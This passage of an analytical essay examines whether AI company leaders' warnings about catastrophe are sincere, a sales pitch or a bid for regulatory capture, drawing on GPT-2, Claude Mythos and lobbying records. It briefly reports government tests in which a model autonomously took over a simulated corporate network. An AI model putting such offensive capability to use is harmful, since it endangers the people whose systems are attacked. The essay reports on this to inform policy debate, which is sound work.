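The September opening fits his description. Amodei never mentions extinction in it, and the most concrete disaster he describes is a botnet, whose damage he measures in dollars. Yet that same weekend he mostly sided with Coxon, who feared everyone would die. Clark's speech, given almost a year before the thread, also supports Coxon. Clark said it was time to be clear about what he thought, and that insiders should be more honest about their feelings, since everyone was anxious and few people discussed it. He described calling Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say he was worried that Amodei continued to be right.

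Coxon was a researcher, not an executive, and his colleagues' replies confirmed that staff were afraid, not that their bosses edited what they said. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, still gave Coxon's account some weight in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus dismisses the extinction forecast as fantasy, but thinks Coxon's three years at the two companies put him in a position to report thinking that was common there, if not universal.

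Coxon says executives soften their warnings. If they do, that counts against the view that they fake their fear, but much less against the view that they use warnings as a cushion. An author who mentions "serious risks" sounds responsible, whereas one who forecasts everyone's death makes people ask why he is still building AI. An executive who used warnings as a cushion would therefore soften them.

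Company leaders also have an innocent reason to soften their warnings. Amodei argued in January that sensational language about AI risk had already provoked one backlash, so he may tone down his fears to keep people listening. Coxon had just left the industry and had no product to protect, but his posts still described its technology as extravagantly as chief executives do. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) quotes one in which he predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight".

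If executives tone down their fears but not their hopes, the balance of praise and warning in their essays is a poor guide to what they believe. Readers can tell from the texts whether a warning is vague and whether a proposal depends on it, and by that standard Pachocki's essay and the later part of Amodei's September opening do better than Clark's speech. The texts cannot show why an author included a particular paragraph, but earlier drafts would help. A draft of the September essay with a passage on extinction struck out would support Coxon, while one in which a publicist had asked for a paragraph on danger to accompany the promised benefits would support the cushion reading.

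## The claim that danger sells the product

Under the cushion reading, a warning makes the praise around it easier to believe. Other critics say the warning works as an advertisement on its own, because only an astonishingly powerful product could kill everyone. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, joked that investors should picture what a firm able to end the world might do for a hedge fund. By March 2023, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) had already listed critics who thought people raised the alarm over AI to increase sales. These critics usually targeted Elon Musk, who warned about AI while developing it.

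### What "criti-hype" means

Many of these critics use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced it in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, which led to his interview in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

Vinsel was complaining mainly about the industry's critics. He thought academics, journalists and documentary makers were taking its promises at face value and recasting them as dangers. A firm boasts that its software can steer people's behavior, the critic replies that this is terrible, and neither checks whether the software can do it. He borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock, who used it to mean problems that it would be nice to have. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the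 Pain Is*, Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024 and scolded scholars for studying newly fashionable technologies instead of those already hurting people.

By 2026 the meaning of "criti-hype" had shifted. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it for "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". That definition requires an insider with a motive, while Vinsel's requires neither but does require the claim to be exaggerated. Criticizing a capability that exists is therefore not criti-hype in his sense, however much publicity the criticism provides. A critic has to find out what the product can do before using the word as Vinsel does.

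### From a warning to a sale

According to the sales claim, a warning implies that the product is powerful and therefore valuable, which attracts investors, customers, recruits and the press. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several of these links, including the idea that talk of existential risk encourages investment by supporting the view that AI will be extremely powerful. It also notes that well-meaning academics and campaigners can unintentionally promote corporate interests this way.

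The inference from danger to power is the easiest to accept. A researcher could test it by giving two groups the same description of a model, adding a warning for one group, and asking both how capable they think the model is. The experiments on two-sided messages come close to this test, but they used flaws such as a broken chocolate bar, which make a product sound worse rather than more powerful.

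The inference from power to value is weaker. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that software that can wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. But something can be powerful without being useful to a business, as nerve gas is. A warning about loss of control also tells buyers that the product may not do what they want, which is a serious flaw in office software. To support this inference, a critic would need evidence that buyers pay more for a model after hearing the warning, or choose it over an equally capable rival.

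The expected response differs by audience:

- Investors would have to value a company more highly than its revenue, growth and demonstrated technology would lead one to expect, and the premium would have to appear after a warning.
- Customers would have to sign up faster after a warning than after an equally impressive announcement without one.
- The danger would have to attract more good recruits than it drives away, and Coxon is an example of someone it drove away.
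- Journalists would have to give a warning more coverage than they give an ordinary product launch, and the coverage would have to bring in money.

The best evidence for this claim is the press coverage. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, and Jones is probably right that companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage. But much of it repeated an accusation that Anthropic was gambling with people's lives, and nobody has shown that it sold subscriptions.

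Bareis (2026) argues in *Ask Me Anything* that nobody can create hype alone, because journalists and users have to spread it. The study examines the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures and articles in *The New York Times* from November 2022 to August 2024, and finds talk of apocalypse among the recurring elements. Because it analyzes only texts, it can't measure how such talk affected sales. Its sample of prominent figures also mixes people who sell AI, such as Altman, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who helped invent the technology and now warn about it.

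Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* reports that many investors urge founders to paint the most ambitious picture of their product that they can. This gives founders a reason to exaggerate, though an ambitious picture need not be a frightening one. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers a theory of why such a picture might keep attracting money. Ordinary hype ends when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises a transformed civilization at some vague later date, so nobody can check it now. Forecasts of extinction are similarly hard to check, though they could still be right.

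### The critics of 2026

In April, the BBC published an article called "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Emily Bender, the linguist who had mocked the warnings of 2023, told the BBC that such warnings were "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and repeated her earlier charge that they are a distraction, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She had made the commercial argument more bluntly in January, saying that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", as quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

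Newport coined the term "doom trolling" for this style of publicity in *Dear AI Companies*, a June response to an Anthropic report on recursive self-improvement. He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick paper about its fear that F-150 pickup trucks will soon burst into flames, then saying it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

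The Ford comparison works against the sales claim, because a paper like that would drive away Ford's customers. If warnings help sell AI, danger must appeal to AI buyers in a way that it does not appeal to truck buyers, and Newport does not explain why. One of his readers pointed out in a comment that oil companies knew about the grave risks of their product in the 1970s and went to great lengths to hide them. One would expect a business to do this if danger were bad for sales.

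The charge returned in several versions after Coxon's resignation. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) presents the warnings as a way of saying that the insiders' work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Researchers say that a model has "goals" because this predicts its behavior well, much as one might say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. Seymour's more original argument is that the doom story treats these figures of speech as real causes, which can then produce further goals such as survival. He may be right about the philosophy, but a break-in does the same damage whether the agents behind it had real goals or only behaved as if they did.

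Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents generate press and impress potential investors. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, observes that hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment followed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Alarm did not frighten investors away, but it may not have attracted them either, since the models also improved a great deal in those years.

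These writers disagree about the sincerity of the warnings more than their headlines suggest. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Serazio says the hand-wringing is part of the pitch "intentional or not". Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, had already written that the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds", while arguing that its language supports the technology's promise of power. Newport leaves the question open. Marx, whose title continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", alleges a purpose, and so does Bender, who speaks of misdirection. The critics who grant good faith are making a claim only about the effect of the warnings, so testing it requires evidence about buyers rather than about the speakers' motives.

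### GPT-2, 2019

Companies have twice attracted wide attention by refusing to release a model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text for several fluent paragraphs. OpenAI held back the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. Headline writers turned this into "too dangerous to release". OpenAI called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Amodei and Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time.

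OpenAI at first let the public download only a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, gave some outside research groups earlier access, and published the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell had found that readers often thought its news stories were credible, and a group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two graduate students at Brown University built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing, so anyone with that much money and some skill could have had it before OpenAI released it.

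GPT-2 is a fair example of a company overestimating a near-term danger, but it only suggests, and does not show, that danger brings in money. OpenAI gained a great deal of publicity, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, but there were other possible reasons for the investment. OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in March, its bots had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April, and Microsoft wanted a large customer for its cloud computing service. OpenAI also had no language model on sale that the warning could have promoted, and it eventually gave GPT-2 away. The decision mainly harmed its reputation, because some researchers accused it of chasing headlines and closing off science.

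### Claude Mythos, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe if careless people gained such abilities. Naureckas quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who called "too dangerous to release" a tactic the industry had used before.

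Anthropic first gave access to the partners in *Project Glasswing*, its program for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them. The eleven outside partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security firm CrowdStrike. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations, and later extended the program to about 150 more. A sales department offering important clients an exclusive preview might draw up a similar list, but so might someone trying to protect the software that most people use.

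Unlike GPT-2, Mythos soon underwent government testing. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find hidden text, and had it carry out simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier ones, in a field that was already improving rapidly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges and became the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

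The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. Quinn stressed in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the institute therefore could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version took over the same network in six of ten attempts and, in three of ten, completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

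In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) took the first evaluation as support for Anthropic's claims. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the institute's tests measured attacks on practice targets, not the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found in real software. But the tests do show that Anthropic did not invent its central claim, a large advance in hacking ability. Mythos is therefore a poor example of criti-hype as Vinsel defines it.

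Mythos may be a better example of danger selling a product. Willison relays Drew Breunig's observation that Mythos kept finding more flaws as testers used more tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. A defender who wants to stay safe must then spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A bank could think AI is overrated in every other respect and still buy Mythos because it fears what criminals will do with a similar tool. This works only while the threat is real or the bank believes it is.

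The Montreal AI Ethics Institute places the Mythos announcement in the tradition of "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". The computer engineer Gene Amdahl coined that phrase in the 1970s to denounce IBM's salespeople for making customers nervous about buying from its competitors. Anthropic was making people nervous about its own model, so the comparison fits closely only where the fear is about what other people's AI will soon do.

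Withholding Mythos also meant that Anthropic could not sell its most capable model to most of its customers. In the summer, US export controls forced it to withdraw a successor, Mythos 5, and it later restored access for some American organizations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Calling a product a threat to national security invites such restrictions, although the government could have reached the same view from the test results.

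### Valuations and revenue

Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the months around the Mythos announcement. It was $380 billion in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). A week after the announcement, investors were offering to invest at a valuation of about $800 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026). In late May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Someone who looked only at those figures might conclude that the warning had added more than half a trillion dollars to the company's value.

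Revenue was growing just as remarkably, however. The table uses run-rate revenue, a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| 2026 | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Mid-April (offers) | about $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| 28 May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

If the warning had made investors value Anthropic more highly than its business justified, they should have paid more for each dollar of revenue. They paid the same in April and less in May. The warning also can't explain Anthropic's $30 billion in revenue, because the company had reached that figure by early April, about when it announced Mythos.

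This is a rough test. Investors often pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, so Mythos might have kept the ratio from falling sooner. The model may also have brought in customers for Anthropic's other products. Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026) lists Mythos among several causes of Anthropic's momentum, along with a surge in consumer users and the spread of its coding tool, Claude Code, among businesses. SiliconANGLE comes closest to naming Mythos as a cause of the valuation, but says only that optimism about revenue from such models "may have been one of the contributors".

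None of these figures isolates the effect of a warning. Anthropic disclosed a more capable model and a danger on the same day, and investors who cared only about the capability would have behaved the same way. A better test would compare two equally strong models, only one of which came with a warning, or track the share prices of listed AI companies in the hours after their executives spoke about catastrophe. Anthropic itself had no public share price in April. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, wrote that month that fear had "worked brilliantly" as marketing, which is a much stronger conclusion than the figures support.

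### Selling AI without the doom

Some of the most successful companies in AI have sold their products without relying on warnings of danger. Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the idea of AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, and by the middle of 2025 Meta said its assistant had a billion monthly users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly attacked predictions of doom, and in October 2025 his company became the first to be worth $5 trillion. Warnings might still help a company without their advantages, since Meta could offer its assistant to billions of existing users, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that warn of danger as well as to those that don't.

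Anthropic has also promoted AI's benefits while seeking investment. When Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, the press was reporting that the company was seeking money at a valuation of up to $40 billion, and Amazon invested another $4 billion the following month. If Amodei thought danger was his best pitch to investors, it would have been an odd time to write about curing diseases. Altman told people in 2023 that "we face existential risk", but Olson noted that by April 2026 Altman and his peers had mostly moved on to talking about jobs. The jobs pitch is easier to understand because an employer can work out what it would save by replacing a worker.

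Serazio supplies some of the best evidence against his own thesis. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials invite viewers to let AI organize a book club, write a child's fan letter or take care of a eulogy. In the ads they pay for, companies apparently choose to make the technology look friendly and useful. The ads could complement the warnings, with the ads reassuring consumers and the warnings impressing investors, but then the claim that danger sells would apply only to investors.

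Public opinion is also evidence against the claim. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular", citing the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of Americans. A year earlier, Pew had found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only one in ten were more excited than concerned. If the warnings were meant to make the public like AI, they have not worked. But people may use a technology they dislike, and a company can sell to businesses whose staff don't want the product. Pew's finding also cannot show how much of the dislike comes from the warnings rather than from job losses, electricity bills or irritation with chatbots.

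### The argument that alarm sped AI up

Marcus thinks the warnings helped the industry even though most of the people giving them meant well. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down accelerated it instead. He says they gave the companies free publicity and far more power than they deserved by announcing that language models would soon change the world, and that they also persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He suspects this is partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop.

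The companies' history supports part of this claim. Seymour notes that fear of AI was among the original reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Musk, one of its early backers, said AI could make humanity extinct. The founders of Anthropic later left OpenAI and started a third competitor with safety as its purpose. In these cases alarm did bring money and talent into the field. But the backers reasoned that someone would build the technology and that it should be someone careful, rather than that a deadly technology must be profitable, as the sales claim suggests.

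It is harder to say how much faster AI arrived as a result. Google was already investing heavily in AI in 2015, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. ChatGPT attracted users because it was useful and fun. Marcus's example of Hegseth is even weaker, since defense officials can want a capable tool without having read forecasts of doom.

Marcus also assumes that the alarm oversold the technology. In an essay he drafted in the summer of 2025, he saw no evidence that AI could outdo human scientists in anything except menial work. That judgment looks wrong now that OpenAI's models are making breakthroughs in mathematics. If the alarmists were broadly right about what was coming, they may have drawn attention to AI without exaggerating it. Marcus's complaint then becomes more troubling, because they would have hastened a real danger.

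### What the word "hype" can hide

Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, object from the left to the claim that danger sells the product. They have no sympathy for AI companies and agree that the industry exaggerates constantly. But they argue that calling something hype only disputes whether the technology can do what the seller promises, and they think the important questions are political, not technical. Even without the exaggeration, governments could still use AI to watch people and employers could still use it against their workers.

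Their main economic example is wages. A company can threaten its staff with software that does their work less well, as long as it is good enough and much cheaper. Cheap clothes took over much of the market in the same way, without being well made. Blix and Glimmer accept that executives' claims that AI will replace office workers are advertising, but only for investors and corporate customers. Workers hear a threat, which can hold down their pay even if the product is mediocre.

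This criticism concerns how people use the sales claim, which could still be true. Proving that a statement is an advertisement doesn't prove that the product is weak. A reader who dismissed the Mythos announcement as marketing in April would have been unprepared for the institute's results a week later. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology, leaving the argument about its future to the right. Blix and Glimmer would describe the political aims differently, but they also want critics to study what companies and governments are doing with AI instead of stopping once they have caught someone exaggerating.

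## The claim that warnings serve to shape regulation

Other critics think company leaders aim their warnings more at governments than at customers. They argue that an executive who calls AI dangerous is encouraging rules that his own company can afford and its competitors can't. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular story about corporate motives and considers it clearly false. The accusation deserves careful consideration because economists have known for decades that companies sometimes want regulation.

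### Why a company might want rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they live under and turn it to their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. It does not require bribery. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that a rule change may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies while costing each member of the public too little to notice, so only the companies turn up to argue. The essay's example is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States. Its staff rubber-stamped inspection reports, and the Obama administration later abolished it. Captured regulators may also keep new competitors out. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between American cities, approved no new major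 airline in 40 years.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle described the alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists want the law to close liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers want the same law because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers profit from a law that the Baptists defend on moral grounds. The two groups need not cooperate or even meet, and the Baptists can be sincere.

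In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its rivals more. The rivals then raise prices or sell less, and the company wins some of their customers.

Some critics think "capture" is the wrong word for what AI companies are doing, because it suggests that someone else created the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, writes that big business already has "custody, as the father of the regulations". Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) summarizes a paper in which Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon find the classic theories of capture too narrow, because governments now depend on technology companies for information and digital infrastructure. This dependence gives the companies influence that a trucking firm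 never had. For example, an official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do must usually ask its developer.

### What a fixed cost does to small and large firms

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire an auditor and report accidents, and this costs $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. A developer with revenue of $50 million that normally keeps a tenth of it as profit would lose its entire $5 million profit. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion and the same profit margin, profit would fall from $500 million to $495 million. The large developer would have a financial reason to support the law if it expected to earn more than $5 million a year from the customers of small rivals that left the market.

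If the law instead exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, the small developer pays nothing. The large one still pays $5 million, but the law no longer drives small rivals out of business.

| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance, no exemption | Share spent with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
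| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption makes the burden lighter for the smallest firm than for the largest, but a firm that has just outgrown it still pays ten times as large a share of its revenue as the largest firm does. Even so, the rule would be a rather weak way for incumbents to hamper serious challengers, because a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can usually survive a cost of 1 percent of that revenue.

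To keep newcomers out, a rule must also be expensive relative to their other costs. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases an estimate by Alexander that safety regulations add at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. On a $1 billion training run, that would be $10 million to $20 million, which a start-up able to raise $1 billion could probably also raise. Alexander favors such rules, so a skeptic might think his estimate is too low, but even 5 percent would keep out few companies that could otherwise afford the computing.

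Delay could cost far more than paperwork. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $100 million a month, waiting one month for approval costs it twenty times as much as compliance does in the example. A company that has already done its testing would wait less than a rival that hasn't started. A revenue exemption does not remove that advantage between two large firms, so it is a stronger objection to the claim about start-ups than to the claim about rivals.

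### From Andreessen to Karpf

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models, though he wanted lighter treatment for small companies. *Regulatory capture*, an essay in the newsletter Hardcore Software, called it highly unusual for an industry's leading firm to be "pleading to be regulated" and said everyone should ask why. Econlib's *Beware calls for AI regulation* argued that OpenAI could keep its profit margins up either by constantly improving its products, which is expensive, or by getting the government to hold off competitors.

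The investor Marc Andreessen gave the accusation its best-known form that June in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast the people who sincerely feared AI as Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI sellers from start-ups and open-source software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Chicago Booth's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* replays a later interview in which Andreessen said officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups because AI would be "a game of two or three big companies". If he remembers the meeting correctly, some officials expected or wanted a concentrated industry, but that wouldn't show that the companies had asked for one or that warnings of extinction had persuaded anybody.

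Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists used this fear to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. Ng is more precise than Andreessen because he identifies who would lose. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot monitor its users or switch it off. A law requiring such control would therefore hurt them much more than it would hurt developers that sell access to a model on their own computers, who can do both.

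The most public quarrel came two years later, just after Jack Clark of Anthropic published his Berkeley speech about the creature in the dark. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the states' enthusiasm for regulating AI was harming start-ups, and he blamed most of it on Anthropic. Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had just supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense.

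Amodei had a stronger argument than Sacks about SB 53, as the worked example suggests. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $7 billion at the time, so it was supporting a law that applied to itself and exempted small rivals. Amodei's point about customers is less convincing. Start-ups that build apps on Claude pay Anthropic, but those that train competing models do not, and Anthropic could want the first group to succeed and the second to fail. Sacks greatly overstated the company's influence. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. Many were about faked images, hiring or children's use of chatbots, and few depended on the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

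By September 2026, writers who rarely agree were making similar complaints. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, and Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, both want someone other than the companies to decide the rules. Noah still wants regulation and calls Trump a fool for saying none is necessary. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and putting it in fewer hands.

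Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a subtler case. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and real fears, but argues that these come second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions and that Amodei's September proposals all benefit the company. He says Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and he expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they get in Anthropic's way. As an alternative, he cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggests that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

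Karpf has identified a real advantage, the one that remains under a revenue exemption. But it is weak evidence of motive. A company would test voluntarily and then ask the government to make its competitors do the same whether it thought testing was vital or wanted to burden them. A proposal that would burden Anthropic more than its rivals would help distinguish between the two motives.

### What the companies supported and opposed

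If the warnings were meant to obtain regulation, the companies that issued them should have lobbied for binding rules when governments proposed them. Their record is mixed, and OpenAI has mostly opposed such rules.

OpenAI was lobbying the European Union by 2022, while officials were drafting the AI Act. It argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category with heavy legal duties. *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes a critic who noticed that the company was seeking lighter regulation while publicly asking governments to get more involved. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

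California's SB 1047 offered a better test of this claim in 2024. The bill would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and it would have made them liable for certain catastrophes. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it, in particular by stopping the state from suing before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

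SB 53, which Newsom signed the following year, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The table compares the two companies whose leaders warn most often with Meta, whose leaders have mostly dismissed talk of extinction.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Opposed |
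| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (proposed in Congress, 2025) | Opposed | Had asked for federal law to override state law | Lobbied for it |
| Code of practice under the EU AI Act (2025) | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Called it a positive step after it passed |
| Election spending (2025–26) | Gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI rules | President Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes most state rules | Funded its own groups against state rules |

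The dispute over the ban on state AI laws only partly fits the capture theory. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs should welcome fifty different state laws, because they would be a nuisance to a large company but could overwhelm a start-up. Yet Meta wanted to stop the states from passing such laws, and OpenAI wanted federal law to override them. Anthropic opposed the ban, as Sacks would predict, but it also asked for a single national standard, which would remove the confusion that a company seeking capture should want. The Senate struck out the ban by 99 votes to 1.

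Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from Andreessen's investment firm. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Brockman donated to the group with his own money rather than OpenAI's, so his donation is weaker evidence about the company than its letters to legislators are. But the donation is still hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten governments into regulating.

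Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, went well beyond disclosure in June 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 when the risks were too uncertain for stricter rules, and that the evidence had since changed. He now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
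- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

Amodei called for government power to block the release of any model found unacceptably dangerous, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, but that complaint better fits the evaluators Amodei proposed later, in September.

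In 2023 Altman wanted a licensing agency, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous." This reversal weakens the theory that OpenAI used fear to get a license that others could not afford, since the company dropped the idea as it grew richer. But it also supports a more cynical reading, because OpenAI seems to have stopped asking for strict rules at about the time it might have gotten them.

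### Capture by weak rules

Specialists worry more about too little AI regulation than too much, whereas people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean that the companies want too much. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in 2024. The experts feared above all that industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, and ten mentioned influence over academics.

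Warnings about extinction could set an agenda, so the interviews don't rule out that companies use them to shape regulation. Nor does a later project by researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities, which examined 100 news stories about four AI events between 2023 and 2025. *Big AI is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms* reports that the most frequent forms of capture were influence over public discussion and knowledge, avoidance of the law, and direct influence on policy. A company can use any of these to weaken a rule. Both studies describe how companies influence regulation, but neither measures how much a warning contributed to a particular law.

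Accusations of regulatory capture can themselves help a company that wants to avoid rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* uses its title phrase to describe an industry complaining of capture in order to block regulation. This tactic works best on people who already distrust big business. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, contends that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying such complaints after Coxon's resignation, but concedes that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI. Andreessen has an obvious interest in opposing regulation, because his firm invests in the start-ups he says it would destroy. That is a reason to check his argument, as he would want readers to check Amodei's, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

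### Whether METR can check Anthropic

The weak kind of capture is the best reason to worry about one of Amodei's September proposals. He wants every developer of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, and named METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, as a suitable evaluator.

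Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks and a government can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator working beside those employees, with the same skills but a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the company matched the salary instead, the evaluator would depend on the company's money. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

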